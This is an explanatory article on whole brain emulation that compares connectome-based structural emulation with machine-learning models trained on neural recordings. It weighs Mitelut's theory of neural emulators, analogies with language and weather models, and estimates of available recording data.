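# Brain models trained on neural activity as a faster route to whole brain emulation

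## Two ways to copy a brain in software

Whole brain emulation, also called "uploading", means building a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal processes closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has achieved it for any animal. The most complete models so far are of worm, larval zebrafish and fruit fly brains, and none is fully accurate, according to *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons's lay summary of a 2025 survey of the field that he led.

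For most of the history of whole brain emulation, its supporters had one method in mind, which was to map the brain's wiring, add rules for how neurons work, and run the result on a computer. This is called structural emulation, or "hi-fi" emulation at recent workshops. Since about 2023, some researchers have argued for a faster method, in which they would record a living brain's activity, usually along with the animal's behaviour, and fit a large machine-learning model to the recordings. The resulting model is called a "lo-fi" or "recording-driven" emulation.

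### Activity and wiring

Neurons are the cells that carry a brain's signals. A human brain has about 86 billion of them, a mouse brain about 70 million, and a fruit fly brain about 140,000. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 in its whole nervous system. A neuron receives input from other neurons, and when that input pushes its voltage past a threshold, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond. The spike travels along a thin fibre called the axon to the synapses, the contact points where one neuron affects another. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire (an excitatory synapse) or less likely (an inhibitory one). Synapses differ in strength, and experience alters them. A brain learns through changes in its synapses and neurons, which are called plasticity. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators,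 spread more widely and change how whole groups of neurons respond.

Researchers have to record from a living brain to see what its neurons do. They can insert fine electrodes into the tissue to detect spikes directly, or engineer neurons to make a fluorescent protein that glows when the cell is active and film the glow through a microscope. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that an implanted electrode chip usually records up to 1,000 neurons, while a microscope can record about a million, sampled some twenty times a second, within an area a few millimetres wide. Scanners such as functional MRI can cover an entire human brain from outside the skull, but they cannot distinguish individual neurons or spikes.

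Researchers need a dead brain to map how its neurons connect. They fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image each slice with an electron microscope, and use software to trace every neuron from slice to slice while people correct the software's mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a brain, or part of one, and the synapses between them. By Schons's count in late 2025, researchers had finished such maps for nine worms and two fruit flies.

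A connectome shows which neurons can influence which others, but gives only indirect clues to how strongly. Recordings of when neurons fired don't show what made them fire. Few datasets contain both for the same individual, because researchers must record the animal while it is alive and then slice up its brain.

### Scan, interpret, simulate

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from a 2007 expert workshop in Oxford, is still the standard account of the structural route. It divides the job into three steps. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, has described a group working on a revised edition.

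In the first step, technicians preserve a brain, cut it up and image every piece. The thinnest axons measure 50 nanometres or less, so most of the workshop's participants settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Sandberg and Bostrom planned around dead tissue because they thought it much harder to scan a living brain without destroying it.

In the second step, software corrects distortions in the images, traces each cell, finds the synapses, assigns each neuron to a type, and estimates the quantities that govern its behaviour, such as the strength of each connection. The results go into a database of the brain's parts.

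In the third step, a computer loads the database and applies equations for how neurons and synapses change over time. The emulation also needs a body and surroundings, simulated or robotic, because people deprived of sensation or movement show mental deficits within days.

Much of the plan's appeal is that it requires little theory. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that a brain can be copied without understanding how it produces thought. If the right parts are connected in the right way and follow the right local rules, the larger patterns should appear on their own. This holds only if details below some level don't matter, much as a programmer can reason about a computer's logic without tracking its electric currents. They called this condition scale separation and accepted that emulation would be infeasible without it. Most workshop participants guessed that the right level was between networks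 of spiking neurons and models that also include ion channels and cell chemistry.

A 2024 fruit fly model is a good example of what simulating a brain from its wiring diagram can achieve. According to Schons, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, took the fly's complete wiring diagram, gave every neuron a simple rule for turning input into firing, and marked each connection as excitatory or inhibitory. When the researchers fed artificial sugar signals to the taste neurons, activity spread through the wiring and matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model reproduced feeding and grooming but not flight, courtship or learning, and most of the virtual brain stayed silent throughout.

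Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Dueweke (2025) reported for the Allen Institute on a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, that ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, though at 1/120th of natural speed. They had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, so the simulation shows that a computer can run a network of that size, but not that the network is wired like a real brain.

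The second step, turning a connectome into a working model, is harder. Randal Koene of Carboncopies calls it the translation challenge. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 but still lack a convincing digital worm. At a 2023 workshop, the bioengineer Barry Bentley suggested that this is because signals outside the synapses matter a great deal. He said that in recordings from the worm, synapses directly connect only about 1 per cent of the pairs of neurons whose activity is correlated. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two neurons can also fire together through a chain of intermediate cells or a shared input. Still, it gave people a reason to ask whether they should start from the wiring at all.

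Cost was another reason for the recording-driven proposal. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million to image and another $7–21 billion to proofread, and could take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks that better microscopy, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and automated tracing could reduce this to about five years and $100 million. The proposal took shape when the older estimates were still current.

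### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator reproduces how one machine's memory and processor work so that another machine can run its programs. In their usage, a simulation need only match outward results, while an emulation must also match the internal causes at some chosen level of detail.

They also stated this more exactly, for a system whose internal state *x* changes over time by a rule *f* and whose output is computed from that state by a second rule *g*. A model simulates the system if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if its own state also changes by the rule *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. They asked only that an emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done, because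 real brains are noisy and perhaps chaotic.

The difference matters most in untested situations. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the writer's brain.

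### Recording instead of mapping

Supporters of the newer proposal would leave out the map, or use it only as a check. In the fullest version, they would record as many neurons as possible in a living animal for as long as possible, along with what the animal did, saw and heard. They would then train a large artificial neural network on the recording. Training starts from random parameters. The network predicts what follows a stretch of data, a program measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats across the whole dataset. Language models learn to continue a text in the same way. Finally, the researchers would run the trained network forward on its own predictions and treat it as the copy.

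In the structural route, each parameter belongs to an identifiable synapse or cell, and recordings are used to tune those parameters and test the finished model. In an activity-trained model, all the parameters are learned from recordings, and no individual parameter has to correspond to anything in the brain. By the 2008 definitions, this looks like a simulation rather than an emulation. Defenders of the approach can reply that recordings from inside the brain constrain a model far more tightly than a diary does, perhaps tightly enough that a sufficiently good predictor would have to work the way the brain does.

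### The workshops and the backers

The proposal got its name and much of its early support at workshops held by Foresight Institute, a San Francisco non-profit that backs early-stage technology. Sandberg and Allison Duettmann, Foresight's head, chaired the first, which brought thirty researchers to Oxfordshire in May 2023. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), working groups came up with eight projects, among them "Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads". That group, whose members the summary does not name, wanted to capture video and audio of a mouse's entire life, infer from it the structure of an artificial network that would behave like the mouse, and build a virtual twin. They would then check the result with a connectome scan and by comparing the twin with the live mouse on new tasks. The plan mentioned no recordings of neurons, so the twin would have been based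 on a record of the mouse's life rather than its brain activity. Participants ranked the project sixth of the eight, and the development grants, of $1,000 to $3,000, went to the top three.

Two speakers at that workshop were in the lo-fi group a year later. Jacob Cannell, an independent researcher, argued that nobody will pay for emulation if it costs more than artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. That argument favours any method that avoids a multi-billion-dollar map. Aurelia Song of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, suggested that transformers, the networks behind modern language models, could learn the regularities of brain structure, though her plan still began with a scan of every synapse.

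Foresight launched an AI safety grant programme in the same year and listed lo-fi uploading among the approaches it would fund. It described lo-fi emulations as more cost-effective than whole brain emulation, which makes them a substitute for it rather than a version of it. One grant went to Catalin Mitelut, a neuroscientist at New York University and the University of Basel, for models of rodent behaviour and a kind of Turing test to judge whether a model had cloned an animal.

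By the second workshop, held in Berkeley in May 2024 with some sixty participants, lo-fi had become one of four official "pathways". *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) summarises the talks, in which supporters of lo-fi had different aims. Mitelut planned to make long recordings from rodents moving freely in open arenas and train a language-model-style network to predict both their neural states and their behaviour. He asked whether modelling activity alone could achieve whole brain emulation without most of the work on mechanism. Patrick Mineault of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, spoke for foundation models of the brain, which are large networks trained on pooled data from many experiments. He was mainly interested in using them for "virtual neuroscience", in which an experimenter can observe every unit in a model, repeat a trial exactly, and test the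 effect of deleting a component, all with fewer animals. A model can be useful for this without copying any individual's brain. Song described one route through functional MRI alone and another through the connectome, and thought a combination of methods had the best chance.

Cannell, Mitelut and Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, another independent researcher, joined the lo-fi working group. The group wanted to imitate a subject's behaviour and recover its internal organisation without relying on low-level detail. Its members included Philip Shiu, who had built the Berkeley fly model from a connectome, so the two camps overlapped.

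Foresight also announced a $1 million "Lo-Fi WBE Mouse Brain Prize" in the 2024 report, alongside a proposed $20 million programme of grants and a grand prize. Rao said the rules, advisory board and application process would follow in the coming months. It is unclear what became of the prize.

AI safety researchers are interested in brain emulation because an emulated human is expected to have human motives, while de novo AI, which engineers build with ordinary machine learning rather than copy from a brain, may have quite alien ones. Many of them also expect AGI soon, perhaps before anyone can map a human brain, so a rougher copy that arrives earlier could be more useful to them than a faithful one that arrives too late.

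Neither point is settled. Schons came to the field through worry about AI risk and says he is now less certain that emulation would help, given how fast AI is moving. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues more bluntly that emulations are not obviously more trustworthy than other AI. Nearly all the evidence comes from worms, fish, flies, mice and monkeys, so any conclusion about people is an extrapolation. Does training on neural activity bring emulation sooner, or does it produce something else under the same name? Would a model of a person made this way want what people want?

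## The argument that a good enough predictor is a copy

Mitelut (2024) gives the most explicit defence of the recording-driven route in *A theory of neural emulators*, a conceptual paper with no experiments. He claims that a model trained only to predict an animal's neural activity and behaviour could become functionally indistinguishable from the animal, even if nobody understood how the brain worked. He thinks such a model would probably be conscious too.

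Mitelut calls the model an emulator, but he uses the term more loosely than Sandberg and Bostrom, who required the model's internal state to change by the same rule as the original's. Mitelut accepts a learned rule as long as its predictions are correct. Like them, he distinguishes emulators from simulators. He argues that an emulator implicitly captures the causes of behaviour because it has to predict the neural activity that produces that behaviour.

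### The equations

Neuroscientists who want to explain behaviour usually look for three functions, according to Mitelut. In simplified notation:

*x*(t) = *Q*( *x*(t−1), *s*(t−1) )

behaviour(t) = *B*( *x*(t) )

reported experience(t) = *C*( *x*(t) )

Here *x*(t) is the state of the measured parts of the brain at time *t*, most often which neurons are spiking, and *s* is sensory input. *Q* describes how one state leads to the next. *B* turns a state into movement, and *C* turns it into an experience that the subject can report. Mitelut restricts *C* to reportable experience because training a model requires something measurable.

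He thinks researchers who work this way make three assumptions: that they can eventually write down *Q*, *B* and *C* as explicit formulas, that the formulas will describe mechanisms without which the behaviour or experience couldn't occur, and that finding them takes data on single neurons or something smaller. Mitelut drops all three. His emulator has the same layout, but neural networks replace the formulas:

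*w*(t) = *N1*( *w*(t−1), *s*(t−1) )

behaviour(t) = *N2*( *w*(t) )

reported experience(t) = *N3*( *w*(t) )

The symbol *w*(t) is the state of the brain when it is divided into regions of a chosen size, which Mitelut calls the granularity. A region might be a single neuron, the tissue around one electrode, or a small cube in an fMRI scan. *N1* learns from recordings how the regions' activity changes over time, while *N2* and *N3* learn to read out behaviour and reports. *N1* can then be given a starting state and run forward on its own predictions to generate a stretch of activity, called a rollout.

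Mitelut describes two kinds of emulator. An ideal emulator is a thought experiment that assumes arbitrarily small regions and unlimited data. He takes it as an axiom that no empirical test could distinguish an ideal emulator from its source, in behaviour or in conscious experience. A scalable emulator is one a laboratory could build from finite recordings at a practical resolution. Mitelut measures its "capacity" by how accurately it predicts neural activity and behaviour, for example on data held back from training. He expects capacity to rise with more data and finer recording, so a model trained on electrode signals should beat one trained on fMRI. He doesn't think today's fMRI data alone would give a perfect emulator, but he sees no theoretical barrier if the dataset were large enough. To assess feasibility, he calculates that recording fifteen rodents for two years would yield about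 as many data points as GPT-4's estimated training set. His graph of capacity against granularity is a hypothesis and isn't based on measurements.

He describes the existence of ideal emulators as essentially a restatement of the universal approximation theorem, which states that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the theorem covers only a bounded range of inputs and concerns what a network could represent, so it doesn't guarantee that training on a finite set of recordings will find the right function.

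A further problem with the fMRI claim is that many different patterns of firing can produce the same average signal in a cube of tissue. If two of those patterns lead to different next states, the signal at one moment doesn't determine the signal at the next, and more data of the same kind won't change that. A network given a long history of the signal can infer some of what is missing, but how much depends on the brain and on the noise in the scanner. The structural route also works only if details below some level don't matter, but Mitelut's argument requires this to be true at whatever level the recording happens to reach.

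### The conjecture about causes

Mitelut argues that a network with internals quite different from a brain's would still have experiences. He bases this on his "path independent neural causality conjecture", in which he proposes that behaviour and conscious experience depend on which neural states occur, and in what order, but not on what caused them.

His evidence comes from experiments in which something outside the brain causes the activity. When surgeons electrically stimulated the brains of awake patients, some patients reported emotions, vivid images or an urge to act. Stimulation has also affected patients' speech or made them lose track of what they were doing. In mice, researchers have used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, to switch on the neurons that respond to a particular sight. The mice then behaved as though they had seen it. Another group tagged neurons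 that were active during a positive experience and reactivated them later, which changed the animals' mood-like behaviour.

Mitelut extends this with a thought experiment. Suppose two neurons receive signals from the rest of the brain. An experimenter cuts the incoming fibres and injects currents that make the neurons fire exactly as before. The spikes are identical, so their downstream effects are identical, and he argues that the subject could not tell the difference. He applies the same reasoning to single synapses, to networks that feed back on themselves, and to the whole brain. He also makes the argument using causal graphs. If the neural states *S1* and *S2* are together sufficient for an experience, then once they are fixed, their usual causes *P1* and *P2* make no further difference to it.

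Finally, Mitelut argues that two identical networks that start in the same state will drift apart, because neurons are noisy and their dynamics may be chaotic. An accurate emulator might drift from the brain no further than a second, identical brain would. He concludes that nobody can say in advance how accurate an emulator must be, and that researchers will have to set the threshold by experiment.

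The stimulation studies give the conjecture some support, but less than Mitelut needs. In every case the rest of the brain was present and working, and it produced most of the effect once the electrode or light had triggered it. Mitelut concedes that stimulation very likely engages specific circuits, and none of the experiments replaced those circuits with software. Some theorists would also reject the conjecture outright. Supporters of integrated information theory, for example, identify consciousness with a system's physical causal structure, which Mitelut says doesn't matter.

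### From reachable states to learned ones

Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't follow that a trained network is a copy. If Mitelut is right, recording every spike in a mouse's brain for an hour and later playing the spikes back into the same brain would make the mouse relive the hour. But the playback device would hold only a recording, with no information about what the mouse would have done if a cat had walked in.

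A copy has to produce the right next state in situations that nobody recorded. In Mitelut's scheme *N1* has to do this, and path independence doesn't bear on whether it has learned to. Mitelut partly recognises this gap. He writes that it isn't enough to show that some neural states can be produced from outside, and that someone must also show that emulators can learn to replicate causality. He doesn't show this himself, and treats it as an empirical question.

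A network trained only on recordings can easily mistake correlation for causation. If an unrecorded neuron drives two recorded ones, the network may learn that the first recorded neuron causes the second to fire. Its predictions will be excellent until someone silences the first neuron, when the real second neuron will keep firing but the modelled one will stop. Mathematical results on identifiability establish when data can rule out such mistakes. Rao's table of risks for the lo-fi route at the Berkeley workshop included a lack of data, the difficulty of covering all the relevant behaviours, and poor reliability in situations unlike the training data.

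The stimulation experiments that Mitelut cites as evidence would make a good test of an emulator. A model of a patient's brain should predict what the patient reports when the surgeon stimulates a given spot, without having been trained on that spot. Zanichelli and colleagues ask for this kind of check in *the state of brain emulation report 2025 launched*, the forum post announcing their 2025 survey. They want researchers to judge models on responses to controlled perturbations as well as on predicted activity and behaviour.

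### What language models show

Without a working emulator, supporters rely on precedents. Mitelut cites large language models as evidence that pure prediction can be useful. The forum post *Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems* (emulations) goes further. It argues that language models seem fairly human despite their alien architecture, and that if networks are that flexible, training one with a roughly human-like architecture on data from brain implants should be the fastest way to human-level AI with human values.

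The post ranks ways of acquiring intelligence by difficulty. Learning from scratch by trial and error in a simulated world is the hardest. Imitating people, as language models do, is easier. Distillation, in which a network learns from a teacher whose internal workings it can observe during training, is easier still. Brain recordings would make imitation more like distillation, and this is the best reason to expect more from them than from text.

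Language models show that a network can learn grammar, facts and style by predicting the next word, without anyone writing down the rules, but not that it learns the writers' mental processes. Schons uses them as his standard example of simulation. Distillation is a better comparison, but an engineer who distils a network can read every unit in the teacher network and give it any input as often as needed, neither of which is possible with a brain.

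A language model is also given every word of the text it has to continue, and it is trained on the pooled writing of millions of people. Emulation requires a model of one particular brain, most of whose state is unobserved. Dan Yamins, a Stanford researcher who builds neural-network models of the brain, calls the language-model analogy "pretty good" in Stanford's *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, but he means a model of how brains in general process information and make decisions, and he expressly excludes any one person's memories. Even that general model is some way off. Most results from such models cover a single brain region, according to an essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, and it is still unclear whether anyone can combine recordings from the whole brain across many behaviours.

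Predicted text is also easier to check than predicted spikes. Any reader can tell whether a paragraph makes sense, but nobody can tell by looking at spikes whether they represent a sensible thought.

### What weather models show

Weather forecasting is a closer match, because a weather model predicts how a physical system changes over time. At the Berkeley workshop, Song used it as a precedent for building emulations from foundation models instead of from the bottom up. In her fMRI route, researchers would train a video model on brain scans.

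Forecasters long relied on programs that solve the equations of atmospheric motion. Newer models, such as DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, learn from past weather. They take the state of the atmosphere, predict the state some hours later, and then use that prediction as the input for the next one, as *N1* would. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that within a few years these models have come to rival or beat the leading physics-based systems on standard benchmarks.

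The best evidence for Mitelut's inference comes from an experiment on one of these models. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) tested whether Pangu-Weather had learned physics or only matched patterns. Hakim and Masanam started the model from a long-term average atmosphere, smoother than any real day in its training data, and added local disturbances. They expected the effects to appear all over the globe at once, since nothing in the training prevented it, but the disturbances spread at realistic speeds. When they put a patch of low pressure into still air, the wind blew towards it, turned with the Earth's rotation, and settled into the expected balance in about six hours. Weak low-pressure systems in the Atlantic faded, while those deeper than about 5 hectopascals grew into hurricanes. When they removed all the moisture from the air, no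 hurricane formed.

So a network trained only to predict can produce plausible results for situations that were not in its training data. Hakim and Masanam claim only qualitative agreement, because they compared the results with theory and earlier studies and did not run the same tests on a physics-based model.

On balance, the evidence on extreme weather points the same way. Van Velthoven and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which three learned models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, underestimated how often the weather broke records and by how much. They attribute this at least partly to the form of the forecast, because a model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the possible futures, and averages are rarely extreme. They also tested four newer models that predict a range of outcomes. These beat the leading physics-based ensemble on record heat and cold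 over land in 2022 at almost every lead time, though their advantage was smaller for the strongest winds. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports a similar result for heat, but does not rule out limits on how far such models can extrapolate.

The point about averages also applies to brains, because the average of two things a person might think next is probably not a thought. An emulator would have to learn the probabilities of different futures, as Mitelut specifies.

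The weather models' internal workings resemble the weather less than their forecasts do. In *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026) tested whether three learned models preserved historical relationships between large atmospheric waves and the later circulation around the Arctic. Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FengWu each departed from the record in a different way, and ordinary forecast errors did not reveal these departures. In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) switched off an internal feature of GraphCast that follows the model's own computational mesh and has no conventional physical meaning. The forecasts got worse, so the model had been relying on something that doesn't exist in the atmosphere.

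That doesn't matter for forecasting as long as the forecast is good. It also doesn't matter if Mitelut's conjecture is right and the predicted neural states are accurate, but it does matter under Sandberg and Bostrom's definition.

The weather analogy is weakest on data. Pangu-Weather trained on 39 years of ERA5, a record of temperature, wind, humidity and pressure on a fine grid covering the whole globe at 13 levels of the atmosphere. According to Schons, the largest single-cell recordings cover about 80 per cent of the neurons in a larval zebrafish, 2 per cent in a mouse, and close to none in a human, often at frame rates or durations well below what modellers want. The same physics applies everywhere on Earth, so every region provides more examples of the same laws. Neurons differ in type and wiring, so what a model learns about one may not hold for its neighbour.

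ERA5 combines observations with a physics-based model, which fills in the places where nobody took a measurement. The forecasting models trained on it therefore learned from data that already reflected decades of work on atmospheric physics. Neuroscientists have no trusted model of the brain that could fill the gaps in their recordings, and if they had one, they would need an emulator much less.

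Weather forecasts are also easy to check against the weather that follows. Even so, Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the ranking of models can reverse when the reference dataset changes. Hakim and Masanam could judge a weather model on situations that had never occurred only because atmospheric theory predicts what should happen in them. No such theory exists for an individual brain, so researchers would have to perturb the animal itself to learn how its brain responds. It is even harder to check whether an emulator experiences anything, because one trained to predict a person's reports would produce those reports either way.

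## What recordings exist and how much would be needed

A model trained on neural activity can learn only from what was recorded. The ideal recording would capture every spike from every neuron and run long enough for a freely moving animal to show everything it can do. No recording has come close to this. Zanichelli and colleagues define a whole-brain recording as one that captures more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at the same time. They found that no one had achieved this at single-neuron resolution in any species. Even in the worm, the best recordings cover only about half of the 302 neurons.

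### What each method captures

An electrode picks up the small voltage change that a nearby neuron's spike causes in the surrounding fluid. It takes 10,000 to 50,000 readings a second, fast enough to time individual spikes. Much of the recent animal work uses Neuropixels probes, silicon needles with 960 recording sites, of which an experimenter can use 384 at once. A needle can reach deep structures, but it detects only the cells beside its track. Several probes in one mouse yield between a few hundred and a few thousand neurons. In a project across 11 labs, the International Brain Laboratory needed 547 insertions in 115 mice to reach 267 brain areas, an average of fewer than five insertions per animal. Implanted electrodes sometimes last for months or years, but each one displaces tissue and provokes inflammation, which limits how many researchers can implant.

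Calcium imaging records larger numbers of neurons, but with less precise timing. It uses a fluorescent protein that responds to calcium, which rushes into a neuron as it fires. With one common version of the protein, the glow takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its peak and another 150 to fade by half, so a quick burst of spikes blurs into one flash. Newer versions respond within a few milliseconds. With these, the microscope limits the timing, because it usually scans the tissue point by point and has less time for each neuron as the number of neurons grows.

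The largest mouse recording covers up to a million neurons across the upper surface of the cortex, but at about two frames a second. Recordings at the twenty samples a second that Schons mentions cover far fewer neurons. In larval zebrafish, whose brains are transparent, the ZAPBench dataset follows more than 70,000 neurons, probably 70 to 80 per cent of the brain, once a second for about two hours. Fruit fly brains are harder to image, despite their small size, because the air-filled tubes that carry oxygen through the tissue distort the light. Researchers who surgically removed some of these tubes imaged the whole fly brain 28 times a second, but too coarsely to distinguish individual cells.

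Most of these animals had their heads fixed in place. A mouse can run about while carrying a microscope that weighs less than three grams, but such a microscope records roughly a thousand neurons.

Depth is a harder limit because brain tissue scatters light. Ordinary fluorescence microscopy works only to about 0.2 or 0.3 millimetres. Two-photon microscopy uses pairs of infrared photons, which scatter less, and reaches 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres. Three-photon microscopy reaches 1 to 1.3 millimetres, enough to image the mouse hippocampus from above, but it is slower and heats the tissue more. *A hair-thin implant opens the entire depth of the mouse brain* (2026) describes a probe that moves along a very thin capillary in the brain and images the tissue around it. The researchers found the same neurons again across sessions, and recorded calcium signals from the visual cortex and the hippocampus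 in one sitting. The probe can image at any depth, but only in a narrow sleeve around the capillary, so its coverage is closer to an electrode's than to a microscope's.

Voltage imaging uses proteins or dyes that respond directly to a cell's voltage, so it can show single spikes. The signal is weak: brightness changes by 2 to 50 per cent for a 100-millivolt swing, while calcium indicators can change by more than 1,000 per cent. Researchers compensate with strong light, which damages the cells and usually limits a session to minutes. The largest such recording covers 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in a single larval zebrafish at more than 200 frames a second. The largest in mice covers a little over 300 spiking neurons for about twenty minutes.

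Optical methods need genetic engineering and a window in the skull, which rules them out for people at present. Single-neuron recordings from humans therefore come from electrodes that surgeons implant for clinical reasons or in trials of brain–computer interfaces. The Utah array, a grid of 96 stiff electrodes, has worked for years in some volunteers but can usually distinguish well under 150 neurons. One study used Neuropixels probes, inserted in eight patients during surgery, to record 596 neurons in total. Each recording lasted 10 to 20 minutes and captured at most about 100 neurons. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. The company reported in 2025 that its first three participants had used it for more than 4,900 hours, though some threads had pulled out of one participant's brain.

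Functional MRI covers the whole human brain but measures blood oxygen, which rises and falls over about ten seconds after neurons become active. A one-millimetre cube of tissue contains tens of thousands of neurons, and more than twenty spoken words can influence a single image. The advantage of functional MRI is that one person can be scanned for many hours, as long as 200 in the most intensive projects.

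| Method | Most neurons at once | Readings per second | Reach | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropixels probes, mouse | Hundreds to a few thousand | 10,000 or more | Deep, but only beside the probe | Hours; some implanted electrodes last months or years |
| Calcium imaging, mouse | About 1 million | About 2 | Outer 0.6–0.8 mm | Hours, repeatable over weeks or months |
| Calcium imaging, larval zebrafish | 70,000–80,000 | About 1 | Most of the brain | About 2 hours |
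| Voltage imaging, larval zebrafish | 25,000–33,000 | Over 200 | A quarter to a third of the brain | Usually minutes |
| Electrodes, human | About 100–150 | 10,000 or more | A few millimetres of tissue | Minutes in surgery, years with implants |
| fMRI, human | No single neurons | About 0.1 in effect | Whole brain | Up to 200 hours per person |

The amount of data in a recording depends on the sampling rate as well as the number of neurons. The million-neuron mouse recording produces about 2 million readings a second (neurons multiplied by sampling rate), while the zebrafish voltage recording produces at least 5 million from about a thirtieth as many cells. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the best recordings have improved about a hundredfold by this measure since 2008. Recording all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain 200 times a second would produce 14 billion readings a second,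 almost 3,000 times the zebrafish figure.

None of these methods records much of the brain's chemistry. Researchers have found between 500 and 850 peptides in the mouse brain, many of them signalling molecules, and have sensors for only a few. If a hormone or peptide changes how a circuit responds, the training data for a model based on electrical activity alone will include the change but not its cause. Recordings in every species are also at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than the animal's lifespan, so they contain very little of the slow learning that makes one animal different from another.

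### How much data there is

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) contains the most detailed review of shared data. One proposal it discussed was to train autoregressive models, which predict the next moment from past ones, on brain activity and behaviour, and then give them virtual bodies. It estimated that about 100,000 hours of open recordings were available for such work, containing 3.3 million neuron-hours (one neuron-hour is one neuron recorded for one hour). Ten datasets held 94 per cent of the neuron-hours.

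This works out at about 33 neurons for each hour of recording. Counting in neuron-hours also overstates the value of imaging. One hour of the million-neuron mouse recording would add a million neuron-hours, nearly a third of the existing total, but an hour of one mouse sitting under a microscope can't contain that much information about mouse behaviour.

The total has probably grown a lot since then. *OmniMouse* (2026) reports training models on 150 billion "neural tokens" from calcium recordings of the visual cortex in 78 mice. If a token is one neuron's activity in one frame, at the 6 to 10 frames a second common in such work, the dataset would hold between 4 and 7 million neuron-hours, more than the entire 2024 count. But these recordings cover one brain region in one species, in animals mounted on a treadmill. An emulator would also need recordings from the rest of the brain and from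 other parts of the animal's life.

The number of neurons recorded at once has also grown. Mineault and colleagues estimate that it doubles every 5.2 years for electrodes and every 1.6 years for imaging. An Allen Institute article from May 2026 gives the overall increase as about a hundredfold in 25 years.

### How many dimensions neural activity has

Researchers might not need to record every neuron if neurons mostly act together. The dimensionality of neural activity is the number of independent patterns needed to describe it. If the activity of a thousand neurons always rose and fell together, it would have one dimension, and recording one neuron would be enough. Low dimensionality would greatly help the recording-driven route, because a modest sample of neurons could then reveal the state of the whole brain.

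The worm data are somewhat encouraging because a few patterns account for most of the variation in activity recorded while the animal is held still, and the number of dimensions can't exceed its 302 neurons. For fish and mice, the number of frames limits how many dimensions a recording can reveal. Two hours of zebrafish activity at one frame a second contains about 7,200 frames, so it can reveal at most about 7,200 dimensions, even though it covers 70,000 neurons.

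The mouse results are less encouraging. In a recording of a million cortical neurons, sixteen dimensions, all related to the animal's behaviour, accounted for about half of the variance. The number of reliable dimensions kept growing as more neurons were included, right up to a million, and most of the additional dimensions had no obvious connection to what the mouse was doing or seeing.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the model. A few dozen dimensions may be enough to predict whether a mouse will run or stop. The other dimensions might be irrelevant to behaviour, or they might include memories and dispositions that only show up in situations nobody recorded. In that case, a model trained on a small sample of neurons could imitate the mouse well but would lack some of what an emulation needs.

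### Counting tokens

Mitelut's comparison with GPT-4 makes the data problem look almost solved. He proposes recording from 128 sites in each of 15 rodents, 1,000 times a second, for two years. He counts each reading from each site as one token, the unit of text (usually a word or part of a word) that a language model predicts.

His multiplication is correct. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so

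15 animals × 63 million seconds × 128 sites × 1,000 readings ≈ 121 trillion tokens.

That is the same order of magnitude as the 100 trillion he gives for GPT-4, which is itself an estimate.

However, a model can learn much less from one of these readings than from a word. The experiment he has in mind would record local field potentials, the summed electrical activity of the tissue around each electrode. These signals change little from one millisecond to the next, so a model could predict the next reading very well by repeating the last one, while learning almost nothing about the animal. Neighbouring words are also related, but predicting the next one from a vocabulary of many thousands often requires knowing something about the subject.

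Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If each reading has a correlation *r* with the one before, and the correlation fades steadily over time, then *n* readings carry about as much information about the signal's average as

*n* × (1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*)

independent ones. Suppose *r* is 0.99, which describes a signal that loses most of its memory of the past over a few tenths of a second. A thousand readings are then worth about five, and 121 trillion tokens shrink to about 0.6 trillion. The value of 0.99 is only an illustration, and a network learning to predict a signal is doing more than estimating its average. On the other hand, the calculation ignores the overlap between neighbouring electrodes, which would reduce the total further.

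Mineault equates a million hours of recording with a trillion tokens, or about 280 tokens a second, whereas Mitelut counts 128,000 a second. At Mineault's rate, the roughly 263,000 hours that Mitelut's fifteen rodents would provide come to about a quarter of a trillion tokens. That is about 460 times less than Mitelut's total and quite close to the corrected figure. The 100,000 hours of open data in the 2024 stocktake would come to only a tenth of a trillion, even if someone could combine recordings from different species and instruments.

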